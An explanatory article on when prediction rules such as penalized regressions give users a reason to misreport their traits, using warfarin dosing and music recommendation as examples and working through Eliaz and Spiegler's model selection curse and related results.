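# Prediction rules that give users no reason to lie, and what they cost in accuracy

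## The prediction problem and what truth-telling means

A prediction rule is a formula that uses facts about a person to guess something else about her, such as what dose of a drug will suit her or what music she will enjoy. A statistician (a person or an automated system) estimates the formula from data on other people and then applies it to a new user. The user reports many of these facts herself. Economists and computer scientists have produced a small literature on whether she does best to report them honestly.

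Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent blood clots. Too high a dose causes bleeding, too low a dose fails to prevent clots, and the right amount varies widely between patients. *A simple formula for predicting the warfarin dose in atrial fibrillation* (Ujjin, Pongbangli and colleagues, 2025) fitted a rule to data from 520 Thai patients. The predicted daily dose is 3 mg, plus 0.02 mg for each kilogram of body weight, minus 0.02 mg for each year of age, and minus 0.4 mg for each mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. A clinic can check all of these, but an earlier rule also uses smoking, which is harder to check. *The impact of non-genetic and genetic factors on a stable warfarin dose* (Wattanachai, Kaewmoongkun and colleagues, 2017) estimated from 250 patients that current smokers need about 4 mg a week more than otherwise similar patients.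 The average dose was 22.3 mg a week.

Suppose a smoker knows that her answer will be used only in such a rule, and that the clinic's only aim is to get her dose right. She can still gain by lying if the statistician's procedure also chooses which traits to use, because a lie can then bring her closer to the right dose. Caner and Eliaz (2021) make this argument in *Non-Manipulable Machine Learning*, rejecting the intuition that she cannot gain.

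People do seem to behave this way with music. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom player and told them different things about how its algorithm learned their taste. Listeners told that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as listeners told that it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half of the participants also reported steering the services they use in daily life, some by ignoring songs they enjoy to avoid getting too many similar ones. Ignoring a song one enjoys gives the system false information about one's taste, though pressing "like" more often is not quite lying. The experiment did not measure whether listeners gained by changing their behavior.

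### The model

Eliaz and Spiegler (2022), in *On incentive-compatible estimators*, set the problem up as follows. A user has K yes-or-no traits, x = (x₁, …, x_K), each equal to 0 or 1, and only she knows them. Her ideal outcome, say a dose or the share of rock against hip-hop in a playlist, is

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_K x_K.

Nobody knows the true effects β. The statistician has a balanced sample of other people, meaning one with the same number of observations, N, for every combination of traits. Each observation is y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise that averages zero. From this sample the statistician computes an estimated rule, f̂. The user then submits a report r, true or false, and receives the prediction f̂(r). Her loss is the squared difference between that prediction and the correct value for her true traits, (f̂(r) − f(x))².

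Caner and Eliaz keep this structure but let traits take any numerical value and allow more traits than people in the sample. They suggest that the noise might come from a record of the dose patients took after some delay, when the ideal is the dose at the onset of symptoms, or from a survey in which viewers misremember what they watched.

The user knows how the statistician collects the sample and which procedure he applies to it, but she does not see the sample. Suppose a smoker needs 26 mg a week, and the estimated rule happens to give smokers 30 mg and non-smokers 25 mg. If she could see the rule, she would call herself a non-smoker and get a dose that is off by 1 mg instead of 4. But she can't see it, and another sample might have produced a rule that errs the other way. So lying is worthwhile only if it benefits her on average over all the samples the statistician might have drawn.

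When she tells the truth, her average loss is E[(f̂(x) − f(x))²], the rule's mean squared prediction error, which we call the honest error. Statisticians use the same quantity to judge how well a rule predicts, so both sides want it to be small.

### Bias, variance and overfitting

The standard way to estimate f is linear regression by ordinary least squares, which chooses the coefficients b₀, b₁, …, b_K that minimize the sum of squared differences between observed and predicted outcomes. In *The Model Selection Curse*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) consider a case with one trait and two observations: a non-smoker with outcome y₀ and a smoker with outcome y₁. Least squares then fits the data perfectly, with b₀ = y₀ and b₁ = y₁ − y₀. This is overfitting, because the estimated effect of smoking, b₁, includes all of the noise in both outcomes.

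To see what it costs, split the honest error in two:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (E[f̂] − f)² + Var(f̂).

The first term is the squared bias, where bias is how far off the prediction is on average over samples. The second is the variance, or how much the prediction varies from one sample to the next.

Suppose smoking raises the ideal dose by 4 mg and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 mg. Under least squares, a smoker receives y₁, which is right on average and has variance 25, so her honest error is 25. If the statistician instead ignores smoking and gives everyone the average of y₀ and y₁, the smoker's dose is 2 mg too low on average. This adds 2² = 4 to her error, but averaging two observations halves the variance to 12.5, so her honest error falls to 16.5. With one observation of each kind, ignoring the real effect of smoking gives better predictions whenever the squared effect is less than twice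 the noise variance. With 100 observations of each kind, least squares is better in this example, with an error of 0.25 compared with a little over 4 for ignoring smoking.

### Three penalties

Penalized regression is a compromise between using a trait in full and ignoring it. The statistician adds a penalty for non-zero or large effects to the sum of squared gaps (S below) and minimizes the total. The tuning parameter λ sets the size of the penalty, and the intercept b₀ is not penalized. In the two-observation example, the estimated effect depends only on the difference D = y₁ − y₀, so there is an exact formula for how each penalty changes it.

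| Procedure | The statistician minimizes | Estimated effect | D = 4, λ = 1 | D = 1, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | S | D | 4 | 1 |
| L0 | S + λ × (number of non-zero effects) | D if D² is at least 2λ, otherwise 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Lasso (L1) | S + λ × (sum of the effects' absolute sizes) | D moved toward 0 by λ, stopping at 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ridge (L2) | S + λ × (sum of the squared effects) | D divided by 1 + 2λ | 1.33 | 0.33 |

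L0 selects variables but doesn't pull the estimates for the ones it keeps toward zero. Ridge pulls every estimate toward zero, which is called shrinkage, but never drops a variable. Lasso both selects variables and shrinks estimates. Eliaz and Spiegler allow any mixture of the three penalties. Caner and Eliaz study Lasso alone and write it as S/n + 2λ × (sum of absolute sizes), where n is the sample size, which only changes the scale of λ.

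No penalty predicts best in every setting. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) uses simulations to compare Lasso with best subset selection, a version of L0 that caps the number of variables instead of penalizing each one. Best subset generally predicted better when the signal was strong relative to the noise, and Lasso when it was weak. Lasso is also far easier to compute. With 500 observations and 100 variables, a laptop finds the Lasso solutions for 100 values of λ in under a hundredth of a second. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes some penalty like ridge as essential when variables far outnumber observations, as in genetics, where there can be millions of variables.

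Selection also happens without an explicit penalty. Wattanachai and colleagues added variables to their warfarin rule one at a time, and each had to be significant at the 5% level to enter. Smoking was the last variable added, with a p-value of 0.039, and it explained 0.8% of the variation in doses. A slightly different set of 250 patients could easily have produced a rule with no smoking term, in which case a patient's answer about smoking would not have affected her dose.

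### What counts as truthful

By lying, a user replaces f̂(x), the statistician's rule applied to her real traits, with f̂(r), the same rule applied to false ones. She prefers whichever estimator has the smaller mean squared error around f(x), so Eliaz and Spiegler describe truthfulness as a set of comparisons of bias and variance.

Which one wins depends on what she believes about β, and that belief is her prior. A rule is *truthful at a prior* if, for a user with that belief,

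E[(f̂(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(f̂(r) − f(x))²]

for every x she might have and every r she might report, where the average runs over samples and over her belief about β. It is *truthful at every prior* if this holds whatever she believes. That sounds like an enormous number of conditions, but it is enough to check the inequality at each fixed β. Being certain of one β is itself a possible belief, and every other belief is an average of such certainties. A rule is *approximately truthful* if a lie can gain at most some small stated amount.

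The smoking example shows the difference between the two definitions. With one observation of each kind and plain least squares, an honest smoker has an error of 25. If she lies, she receives y₀, which is 4 mg too low on average and just as noisy, so her error is 16 + 25 = 41. She should tell the truth. If the statistician has 100 non-smokers and still only one smoker, honesty still gives her an error of 25, but lying gives her 16 + 0.25 = 16.25, because she swaps a very noisy dose for a steady one that is somewhat too low. If she believed the effect of smoking to be 6 mg instead of 4 mg, lying would give her an error of 36.25 and she would be honest again. With this sample, the rule is truthful at the 6 mg belief but not at the 4 mg belief, so it is not truthful at every prior. This incentive to lie arises without any penalty. Eliaz and Spiegler assume a balanced sample largely because it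 makes least squares truthful, so any remaining incentive to lie must come from the penalty.

Caner and Eliaz use a slightly weaker definition of truth-telling for Lasso. They also average over the user's possible traits, as if she chose a reporting policy before learning her traits. The difference matters little in their case, because the condition they find also guarantees honesty for each particular set of traits.

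According to both pairs of papers, none of this requires users to compute expected squared errors in their heads. If a rule fails the definition, a user would be well advised to lie whether or not she has worked that out, and others could make a business of working it out for her, much as consultants sell advice on search rankings. Some lies are also easy to try. A user can delete her cookies (files that websites use to track her visits) and see whether the recommendations improve.

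### Honest data as an equilibrium

So far we have assumed that the reports in the sample are honest. Caner and Eliaz offer two ways to justify this. The data might come from another source, such as a marketing survey, in which nobody has a reason to lie. Or one can read truthfulness as a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant gains by changing her behavior while the others keep to theirs. Here that means that if everyone else has reported honestly, the next user does best to report honestly too. Strategyproofness is a stronger property, under which honesty is best for each user whatever the others report.

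Under the equilibrium reading, truthfulness means that a user has no reason to lie when everyone else is honest. It does not explain how users would come to be honest in the first place. Suppose that every user reports the opposite of the truth about smoking. With a balanced sample and least squares, the estimated effect changes sign, so a user who also reports the opposite gets the same prediction she would have gotten if everyone had been honest. Universal lying is then also an equilibrium.

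The statistician also can't tell from the reports alone whether users lied. In Caner and Eliaz's example, half the population has a trait, so if everyone lies about it, half still report having it. The outcomes don't help unless the statistician already knows the direction of the effect, because the false data match honest data from a world in which smoking lowers the dose. Few traits split 50-50, and outside figures can expose some lies. If 20% of users smoke and everyone lies, for example, 80% will claim to smoke. But lies can also cancel. If 5 smokers in every 100 users deny smoking and 5 non-smokers claim to smoke, the total is still 20. Any reason to trust the reports therefore has to come from the incentives that the procedure creates.

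### What "harming" the procedure could mean

In their 2021 working paper, Caner and Eliaz asked how to fix the procedure so that users tell the truth "without harming its estimation properties". That condition is essential because truthfulness alone is easy to achieve. As Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, a rule that ignores every report is strategyproof.

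The harm from ignoring the reports depends on what one counts. Ujjin and colleagues compared their warfarin formula with a flat 3 mg a day for everyone. For 39.2% of the patients used to build the formula, it came within 20% of the dose that worked. The flat dose did so for 38.7%, almost the same share. But the flat dose was more than 20% too high for 44.0% of patients, compared with 27.3% for the formula. Among patients aged 70 or over, the figures were 57.3% and 30.3%.

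In the theory, harm could mean several things. The most direct is a larger honest error at a given sample size, which here means the accuracy the statistician gives up with these 200 patients. Another is the loss of consistency, the property that the estimates converge to the truth as the data grow. Consistency is easier to achieve, since two procedures can both converge while one has twice the error of the other at any sample size a clinic will ever see. Caner and Eliaz focus on large samples and look for a λ high enough to remove the incentive to lie but low enough to keep Lasso consistent.

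Huang and colleagues use the remaining measure, the worst case, which is the largest possible ratio of a rule's squared error to that of the least-squares fit to the true data. In their setting, with d coefficients to estimate, the lowest worst-case ratio that a strategyproof rule without randomness can achieve is d + 1. For a formula with four coefficients, like the simple warfarin rule, that means up to five times the squared error of the least-squares fit. The ratio may be much smaller on typical data.

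### Who wants what

The answer also depends on what users want and on what their reports do. In the model above, the goals are largely shared because both the user and the statistician want an accurate prediction. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) treats recommendation systems as an example of such shared goals, and notes that strategic behavior can then improve outcomes for both sides. But a statistician who uses Lasso minimizes a penalized sum, and the result is generally not the prediction that would be best given the user's beliefs. Eliaz and Spiegler acknowledge this gap and ask whether it is ever wide enough to make lying worthwhile.

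Other users want a particular outcome, whether or not the prediction is accurate. A loan applicant wants the loan even if she is unlikely to repay it. Her motive to lie comes from her own aims, and Caner and Eliaz expect that no choice of λ will remove such a motive when the two sides' interests conflict. They see two possible solutions, which are to compensate the user or to use a statistically worse procedure, for instance by deliberately adding noise.

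Other users supply the reports that train the rule. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the statistician already knows everyone's traits, and each user reports her own outcome y, hoping to pull the fitted value at her traits toward the truth about her. She may want only an accurate prediction for herself, but her report also changes everyone else's predictions. In practice, wanting an accurate prediction can overlap with wanting a particular outcome. Huang and colleagues cite the clothing chain Zara, which used store managers' shipment requests in its demand forecasts, and whose managers often inflated those requests when popular items were scarce.

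## Why choosing variables can reward a lie

*The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2019) shows that a smoker can sometimes get a better dose by claiming to be a non-smoker, even though she and the statistician both want her to get the right one. The incentive to lie comes from the step in which the statistician decides whether to use her answer at all.

The sample again holds just one non-smoker, with recorded dose y₀ = β₀ + ε₀, and one smoker, with recorded dose y₁ = β₀ + β₁ + ε₁. The noise terms are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero. Eliaz and Spiegler concede that this is as far from "big data" as one could imagine. But it has roughly as many variables as observations, which is the reason people use penalties on big data.

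The statistician chooses b₀ and b₁ to minimize

(y₀ − b₀)² + (y₁ − b₀ − b₁)² + c₀ × (1 if b₁ is not zero) + c₁ × |b₁|.

Here c₀ is the weight on the L0 penalty and c₁ the weight on the Lasso penalty. The solution depends on the difference between the two recorded doses, D = y₁ − y₀:

- b₁ = D − c₁ if D is at least c₁ + √(2c₀)
- b₁ = D + c₁ if D is at most −c₁ − √(2c₀)
- b₁ = 0 otherwise
- b₀ = (y₀ + y₁ − b₁)/2 in every case.

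(Eliaz and Spiegler print the cut-off as √(c₁² + 2c₀). The two versions agree when the statistician uses only one of the penalties, as in everything below, but minimizing the sum with both gives the cut-off above.)

The last line of the solution says that the non-smoker's dose, b₀, and the smoker's dose, b₀ + b₁, always lie at equal distances on either side of the average of the two records. So if the rule gives smokers more, a smoker should want to lie exactly when her ideal dose is below that average, because the non-smoker's dose is then the closer of the two. In symbols, her squared error when honest minus her squared error when lying is

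gain from lying = b₁ × (ε₀ + ε₁ − β₁).

She can't see the noise, so what counts is the average of this expression over all possible samples.

### No noise, or no penalty

Two things have to be present before a lie can pay: noise in the sample and a penalty that can remove the trait.

Without noise, the gain from lying is −b₁β₁. Penalties pull the estimated effect toward zero but never past it, so b₁ is either zero or has the same sign as β₁, and the gain can't be positive. For example, if smoking truly adds 4 mg and the statistician uses Lasso with c₁ = 1, he estimates an effect of 3 mg. Smokers then get 0.5 mg too little and non-smokers 0.5 mg too much. A smoker who lies ends up 3.5 mg short instead of 0.5 mg short. The penalty makes the statistician aim at something slightly different from what she wants, but the difference is too small to make her lie.

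With the noise back and the penalty removed, least squares predicts y₁ for a smoker who tells the truth and y₀ for one who lies. Both predictions are equally noisy, but y₀ is also off by β₁ on average. Lying therefore adds β₁² to a smoker's expected squared error, so telling the truth is best whatever she believes about β₁.

Least squares being right on average can't fully explain this, because it is also right on average in unequal samples, where it fails.

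### Unequal samples

Suppose the sample has N₀ non-smokers and N₁ smokers, and the noise has variance σ². With least squares, an honest smoker's error is σ²/N₁. If she lies, it is β₁² + σ²/N₀. Lying therefore pays whenever

β₁² < σ²/N₁ − σ²/N₀.

With one smoker and very many non-smokers, the right-hand side is close to σ², so the smoker gains by lying whenever the effect of smoking is smaller than the standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation is 5 mg, any effect under 5 mg is small enough. If smokers outnumber non-smokers, the non-smokers may want to lie instead.

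With any imbalance between the groups, users have a reason to lie under some prior, since some effect is always small enough to satisfy the inequality. Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) prove this in a longer working paper, *Incentive Compatible Estimators*. The gain from lying can be small, however. With 200 non-smokers, 50 smokers and the same 5 mg of noise, lying helps only if smoking changes the ideal dose by less than about 0.6 mg, and it can reduce a smoker's error by at most 0.375, from the already small 0.5 that results from honesty.

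Models fitted to real patient data can also reward a false answer. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) studied a model that uses sex and race, among other data, to predict whether critically ill patients with acute kidney injury will die in intensive care. In their data on 2,066 patients, men in the "other" race category would have had a 5.6% improvement in test error by reporting any different category. They attribute such cases partly to models that are too simple to capture how traits combine, and partly to choosing between models by their accuracy for the whole population. But they examined one model after it was fitted, and some samples will produce a rule that favors a lie by chance. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model the user doesn't see the rule, so she has a reason to lie only if lying would help her on average.

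### A case where lying pays

Suppose again that there is one smoker and one non-smoker, and that smoking raises the ideal dose by 1 mg. A recorded dose is 1 mg below the patient's ideal with probability 3/4 and 3 mg above it with probability 1/4, so the noise has mean zero and variance 3. The noise has the same form as in Eliaz and Spiegler, with numbers chosen here to keep the arithmetic short. The statistician applies only the L0 penalty, with c₀ = 8, so he includes smoking in the rule only if the two recorded doses differ by at least 4 mg.

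There are four possible samples. The table measures doses from the non-smoker's ideal, so a smoker's ideal dose is 1.

| y₀ | y₁ | Probability | Does the trait enter? | Smoker's dose: honest / lying | Squared error: honest / lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 9/16 | No | −0.5 / −0.5 | 2.25 / 2.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/16 | No | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | No | 3.5 / 3.5 | 6.25 / 6.25 |
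| −1 | 4 | 3/16 | Yes | 4 / −1 | 9 / 4 |
| Average | | | | | 3.39 / 2.45 |

In the first three samples her answer makes no difference. It matters only in the fourth, where the statistician estimates the effect of smoking at 5 mg when it is really 1 mg. Honesty then gives her 3 mg too much, and lying gives her 2 mg too little. So she should lie, even though she does not know which sample the statistician has. If he has one of the other three, the lie costs her nothing. (A non-smoker should be honest: in the fourth sample the truth costs her 1 and a lie would cost her 16.)

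The next table shows how the smoker's choice changes with the penalty.

| Penalty c₀ | Values of D at which the trait enters | Honest smoker's error | Lying smoker's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | All (1, 5 and −3) | 3 | 4 |
| Above 0.5, up to 4.5 | 5 and −3 | 3.53 | 3.16 |
| Above 4.5, up to 12.5 | 5 | 3.39 | 2.45 |
| Above 12.5 | None | 1.75 | 1.75 |

With a very low penalty, the rule never removes the trait, so it is the same as least squares, which gives users no reason to lie. Lying also gains nothing when the penalty is very high, because the rule always removes the trait. At any penalty in between, a smoker who knows that the effect is 1 mg has a reason to lie.

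Always ignoring the trait also gives the smallest error here, but the statistician doesn't know how large the effect is. If smoking raised the ideal dose by 6 mg, ignoring it would give a smoker an error of 10.5, compared with 3 for least squares. He uses a penalty in the middle range because he hopes to keep large effects and drop small ones.

Whether lying helps also depends on what the user believes. Suppose she thinks smoking is equally likely to raise or lower the ideal dose by 1 mg. If it lowers the dose, the rule uses the trait only when the records are y₀ = 3 and y₁ = −2, and in that sample her loss is 1 if she tells the truth and 16 if she lies. Lying is therefore as likely to raise her loss by 15 as to lower it by 5, so she should be honest. With c₀ = 8, the rule is truthful at that prior but not at every prior.

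The result doesn't depend on the artificial assumption that noise takes only two values. In their working paper, Eliaz and Spiegler also consider a drug that doctors should give right after an event such as a stroke. The patients in the sample got it late, and the delay makes the dose they needed look larger than it should be. If the delays follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few very long ones) and c₀ = 2, a patient with the trait gains by lying at each of the four effect sizes Eliaz and Spiegler report, from 0.25 to 1. Working out the integral gives a modest expected gain of about 0.16 when the true effect is 0.5 and only 0.01 when it is 1, in units where the noise has variance 1.

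### The likeness to the winner's curse

Eliaz and Spiegler named the effect after the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose several oil companies bid for a field that is worth the same to all of them, and each has a rough estimate of how much oil it holds. The estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest one tends to win, and the highest estimate is probably too high. A careful company therefore considers what the field is likely to be worth *if its bid wins*, and bids less.

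The smoker's answer matters only if smoking enters the model, just as a bid matters only if it wins. When deciding how to answer, she should consider the effect the model is likely to estimate in that case, which is called the pivotal event. In the example, least squares estimates smoking's effect correctly on average, but the estimate is five times too large whenever it passes the 4 mg cut-off.

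Statisticians know this kind of exaggeration well. Van Zwet and Cator (2021) explain in *The significance filter, the winner's curse and the need to shrink* that people who look only at statistically significant results will overestimate the effects, especially in studies with little power to detect them. An effect that only just qualifies, like the smoking term in the warfarin rule of Wattanachai and colleagues, may well have been overestimated.

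Unlike the bidder, who can lower her bid by any amount, the smoker can only say yes or no. Saying no removes the whole estimated effect of smoking from her dose, including the part that is real. Lying therefore helps her only if the estimate is so much too high that the non-smoker's dose, with whatever error it already contains, is closer to the right amount for her than the smoker's dose.

A statistician who shared the user's beliefs could remove her incentive to lie by picking, for each sample, the dose with the smallest expected error for the trait she reports. She could never gain by lying to him. If she smokes, for example, he could have given her the non-smoker's dose, but he judged another to be better for her. Penalized regression doesn't choose estimates this way. One can derive Lasso estimates from a particular set of prior beliefs, but Eliaz and Spiegler point out that there is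 no reason to think a user holds those beliefs, or that the resulting estimates are best for her.

It is less clear whether people would find a lie that would benefit them. In *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms* (Hagenbach and Salas, 2025), participants chose which facts about themselves to reveal to an algorithm so that it would guess another fact badly. Fewer than 40% of their decisions were optimal. Their task was different, since they were working against the algorithm and could only hide facts, not invent them, but it was probably easier than working out what an unseen sample must look like for one's answer to matter.

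### Why symmetric noise restores honesty

In the example, most records are slightly too low and a few are much too high. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that the incentive to lie requires this asymmetry. If the noise is symmetric around zero, so that an error of +3 is as likely as an error of −3, the rule is truthful at every prior for any mixture of the L0 and Lasso penalties.

To see why, change the noise in the example to +2 or −2 with equal probability. The trait again enters only when D = 5, so the statistician again estimates an effect of 5 mg instead of 1 mg. But now the records are y₀ = −2 and y₁ = 3. If the smoker tells the truth, she gets 2 mg too much, for a squared error of 4, and if she lies, she gets 3 mg too little, for a squared error of 9. She should therefore tell the truth, even though the estimate is as exaggerated as before.

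The source of the exaggeration has changed. With lopsided noise, a large gap between the records almost always means that the smoker's record is far too high and the non-smoker's is only slightly too low. Taken together, the two doses are then too high, and the lower one suits the smoker better. With symmetric noise, the gap is as likely to come from an error in the non-smoker's record as from one in the smoker's.

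In the proof, the smoker's expected gain from lying is the average of b₁(ε₀ + ε₁) minus β₁ times the average of b₁.

*The average of b₁(ε₀ + ε₁) is zero.* The estimate b₁ depends on the noise only through the difference ε₁ − ε₀. For example, the errors ε₀ = −1 and ε₁ = 3 have the same difference as ε₀ = −3 and ε₁ = 1, so both pairs give the same b₁, but their sums are 2 and −2. Every pair of errors has a partner with the same difference and the opposite sum. Under symmetric noise the two pairs are equally likely, so their contributions to the average cancel.

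*The average of b₁ has the same sign as β₁, or is zero.* Suppose β₁ is positive. Eliaz and Spiegler integrate by parts, but this argument is shorter. Let t = ε₁ − ε₀, so D = β₁ + t. Symmetry makes t and −t equally likely, so for each positive t we can pair the samples where D = β₁ + t with those where D = β₁ − t. The first D is positive and at least as far from zero as the second. Since b₁ never gets smaller in size as D moves away from zero, and changes sign when D does, the two estimates add up to at least zero.

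The smoker's expected gain from lying is therefore −β₁ times a number with the same sign as β₁, so it is never positive. A non-smoker's gain from lying is −b₁(ε₀ + ε₁ + β₁), and the same two steps show that it is never positive on average either. The argument also works with more data, as long as the sample is balanced, because averages of symmetric noise are symmetric. It does not extend to several traits, where a person can gain by lying even when the noise is symmetric.

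How reassuring this is depends on the data. Measurement error is often close to symmetric, but delays, costs and quantities that can't fall below zero often have a long tail on one side, as in the stroke example.

### Large samples

To see whether more data would solve the problem, suppose the statistician has N smokers and N non-smokers and multiplies the penalty by N, so that the penalty per observation stays the same. The formulas above still hold, with the average noise in each group in place of ε₀ and ε₁.

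Let the noise be −1 or some larger positive value d, with probabilities that make it average zero, and suppose that it can push the difference between the two groups past the cut-off. Eliaz and Spiegler show that, as N grows without limit, lying pays a smoker if the effect β₁ is positive and

β₁ < c₀ / (√(2c₀) + 2d/(d − 1)).

With d = 3 and c₀ = 8, the right-hand side is 8/7, or about 1.14, so a smoker who believes that the effect is 1 mg still does better by lying, however large the sample. With one observation of each kind and the same penalty, lying helps for effects up to 2 mg. More data therefore narrows the range of effects for which lying helps, but doesn't eliminate it. The range shrinks to zero as d approaches 1 and the noise becomes symmetric. With a lower penalty of c₀ = 2, the limit is 0.4 mg at d = 3 and about 0.08 mg at d = 1.1.

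This is true even though the average noise in each group goes to zero as the sample grows. In a large sample, the estimated difference is almost always close to the true 1 mg, and the trait enters only in the very rare case where the estimate reaches 4 mg. According to large deviations theory, when something very unlikely happens, it almost certainly happens in the least unlikely way. Here that means the smokers' records are too high by 2.12 mg on average and the non-smokers' are too low by 0.88 mg. A smoker then gets an error of 4.5 for reporting honestly and 3.53 for lying.

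Such samples quickly become negligibly rare as the number of observations grows. With one observation of each kind, the trait enters with probability 3/16. With four of each the probability is 1.8%, and with ten of each it is about 1 in 34,000. The smoker's expected gain from lying falls from 0.94 to 0.02 and then to 0.00005. The gain stays positive, so the rule is not strictly truthful, but it is approximately truthful, with an error that shrinks exponentially. Eliaz and Spiegler compare the smoker to a voter in a large election, who is almost indifferent because one vote almost never decides the result.

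They also reply in the working paper that small gains can add up if a user follows the same habit, such as deleting cookies, across many problems. That could matter when samples are tiny. But with ten observations of each kind, she would have to lie in about 19,000 such problems to gain as much as she does from one lie when there is a single observation of each.

In practice, statisticians lower the penalty per observation as the sample grows. If it stayed fixed at c₀ = 8, they would ignore a real 1 mg effect however much data they had, leaving everyone's dose half a milligram off, while the error of least squares would go to zero. Lowering the penalty makes the trait enter more often, but Eliaz and Spiegler left open whether the penalty falls fast enough to remove the incentive to lie. Caner and Eliaz later studied that question for Lasso.

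## Several characteristics: lying to correct the rule's bias

With one trait, symmetric noise is enough to make users honest. But Eliaz and Spiegler (2022) show that with several traits, a penalized rule can reward a lie even when the noise is symmetric, and sometimes when there is no noise at all. Penalties bias the prediction, and a user may have a good idea which way her prediction is biased. She can then reduce that bias by giving a false answer about one trait. This reason for lying is simpler than the model selection curse.

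The model is the one described earlier, with K traits and normally distributed noise. A balanced sample must include every combination of traits, and there are 1,024 combinations for ten traits and more than a million for twenty. Eliaz and Spiegler acknowledge that this requirement rules out samples with fewer people than traits, which are a common reason to use penalties. The other common reason, a belief that most traits have no effect, still applies.

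### How each answer moves the prediction

In a balanced sample, people with a trait and people without it have the same mix of all the other traits. Least squares therefore estimates the effect of each trait as the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. The penalty then shrinks or drops each estimate separately, which gives b₁, …, b_K. The intercept adjusts so that the average prediction in the sample equals the average outcome, ȳ. The prediction for a user is then

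ȳ + ½ × (the sum of b_k over traits she says she has) − ½ × (the sum of b_k over traits she says she lacks).

Each answer moves the prediction up or down from the average by half the trait's estimated effect, so changing an answer moves it by the full estimated effect. If the statistician drops a trait, everyone gets a prediction halfway between the one that suits people with the trait and the one that suits people without it.

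Suppose there is no noise, and three traits change the ideal dose by 1.1, −0.9 and −0.9 mg. The statistician uses an L0 penalty that drops any effect smaller than 1 mg, so he keeps only the first trait. A patient with none of the traits needs 5 mg, while the average patient in the sample has half of each effect and needs 4.65 mg. The rule therefore gives 4.1 mg to anyone who denies the first trait and 5.2 mg to anyone who claims it. An honest patient with none of the traits gets 0.9 mg too little, for a loss of 0.81, but by falsely claiming the first trait she would get only 0.2 mg too much, for a loss of 0.04.

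A lie that moves the prediction in the right direction helps only if it moves it by less than twice the original error. Dropping only one of the −0.9 mg traits would leave her 0.45 mg short, and a lie that moves the prediction by 1.1 mg would overshoot by more than that. Dropping both leaves her 0.9 mg short, so the same lie brings the prediction closer. The example therefore needs three traits. Without noise, an L0 rule with one or two traits is truthful, because a single dropped effect is smaller than any effect the statistician keeps.

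In their 2018 working paper, Eliaz and Spiegler contrast this with the model selection curse, where the user thinks about the samples in which the rule includes the trait she might lie about. Here she lies about the first trait because the other two are missing from the rule. They call this an externality between variables.

### Why only the bias matters

With noise, variance matters as well as bias. If the sample were unequal, a user might lie to get a less noisy prediction. She has no such reason here, because the variance is the same whatever she reports.

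To see this, look again at the formula for the prediction. Her report only decides whether each ½b_k has a plus or a minus sign. With normal noise and a balanced sample, ȳ and all the estimates are statistically independent, and the variance of a sum of independent terms doesn't depend on their signs. Every report therefore has the variance

Var(ȳ) + ¼ × [Var(b₁) + … + Var(b_K)].

That leaves the squared bias. Let e(β) be the average estimate, over all possible samples, of an effect whose true size is β. Let t_k be 1 if the user has trait k and −1 if she doesn't. If she is honest, her prediction is off on average by

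½ × Σ t_k (e(β_k) − β_k).

If she lies about a set of traits M, the average prediction moves by −Σ t_k e(β_k), where the sum runs over the traits in M. Squaring both biases and subtracting gives the result that Eliaz and Spiegler state as Lemma 4:

loss from lying − loss from honesty = [Σ_{k in M} t_k e(β_k)] × [Σ_{all k} t_k β_k − Σ_{k not in M} t_k e(β_k)].

She gains by lying whenever this product is negative. In the three-trait example, the product is −1.1 × 0.7 = −0.77, which equals 0.04 − 0.81.

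It follows that least squares is truthful. Its estimates are right on average, so e(β) = β and an honest user's prediction has no bias. A lie can only add bias, and it can't reduce the variance. The noise doesn't have to be normal, as long as it averages zero, is independent and has the same distribution for everyone, because the estimates are still uncorrelated with each other and with ȳ.

### With noise, two traits are enough

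With normal noise, every penalty in the model makes estimates too close to zero on average. This is true of L0 as well as Lasso and ridge, even though L0 leaves the estimates it keeps unchanged. Suppose the statistician keeps a trait only if its estimated effect is at least two standard errors from zero, roughly the usual 5% test, and the true effect is −1.5 standard errors. He drops the trait in 69% of samples. In the rest, his estimate averages −2.6, and this exaggeration is the source of the model selection curse. Over all samples, counting the dropped estimates as zeros, the average is −0.81, which is closer to zero than the true effect.

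Suppose a second trait has a true effect of 0.3 and an average estimate of 0.08. (These numbers are chosen here for illustration, with noise of variance 1 and one observation for each of the four combinations of traits, so one standard error equals 1.) A user with neither trait should get a prediction well above average because she lacks the trait with the large negative effect, but the rule underestimates that effect, so her prediction is on average 0.23 too low. If she falsely claims the 0.3 trait, it is only 0.15 too low, and her expected squared error, including the variance, falls from 0.78 to 0.75.

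The gain is modest, but the example works for any rule with an L0 or Lasso penalty and at least two traits. Eliaz and Spiegler prove this by choosing one large effect and one small one. The user gains by lying if the two effects pull her ideal outcome in opposite directions and the small effect is smaller than the amount by which the rule underestimates the large one. She lies about the trait she thinks matters less to offset the rule's underestimate of the other's effect. She can be honest about the more important trait, since denying it would move the prediction much too far.

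The lie makes the prediction for this user more accurate, so it causes no problem unless the statistician also relies on her answer for something else. Caner and Eliaz give the example of a medical platform that schedules tests according to what patients report about smoking, drinking and exercise. A false answer that improves a patient's dose could still get her the wrong tests.

### Beliefs that keep users honest

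A user needs to know something about the effects of several traits to find a lie that helps her. Eliaz and Spiegler identify two kinds of belief under which she doesn't know enough to do so.

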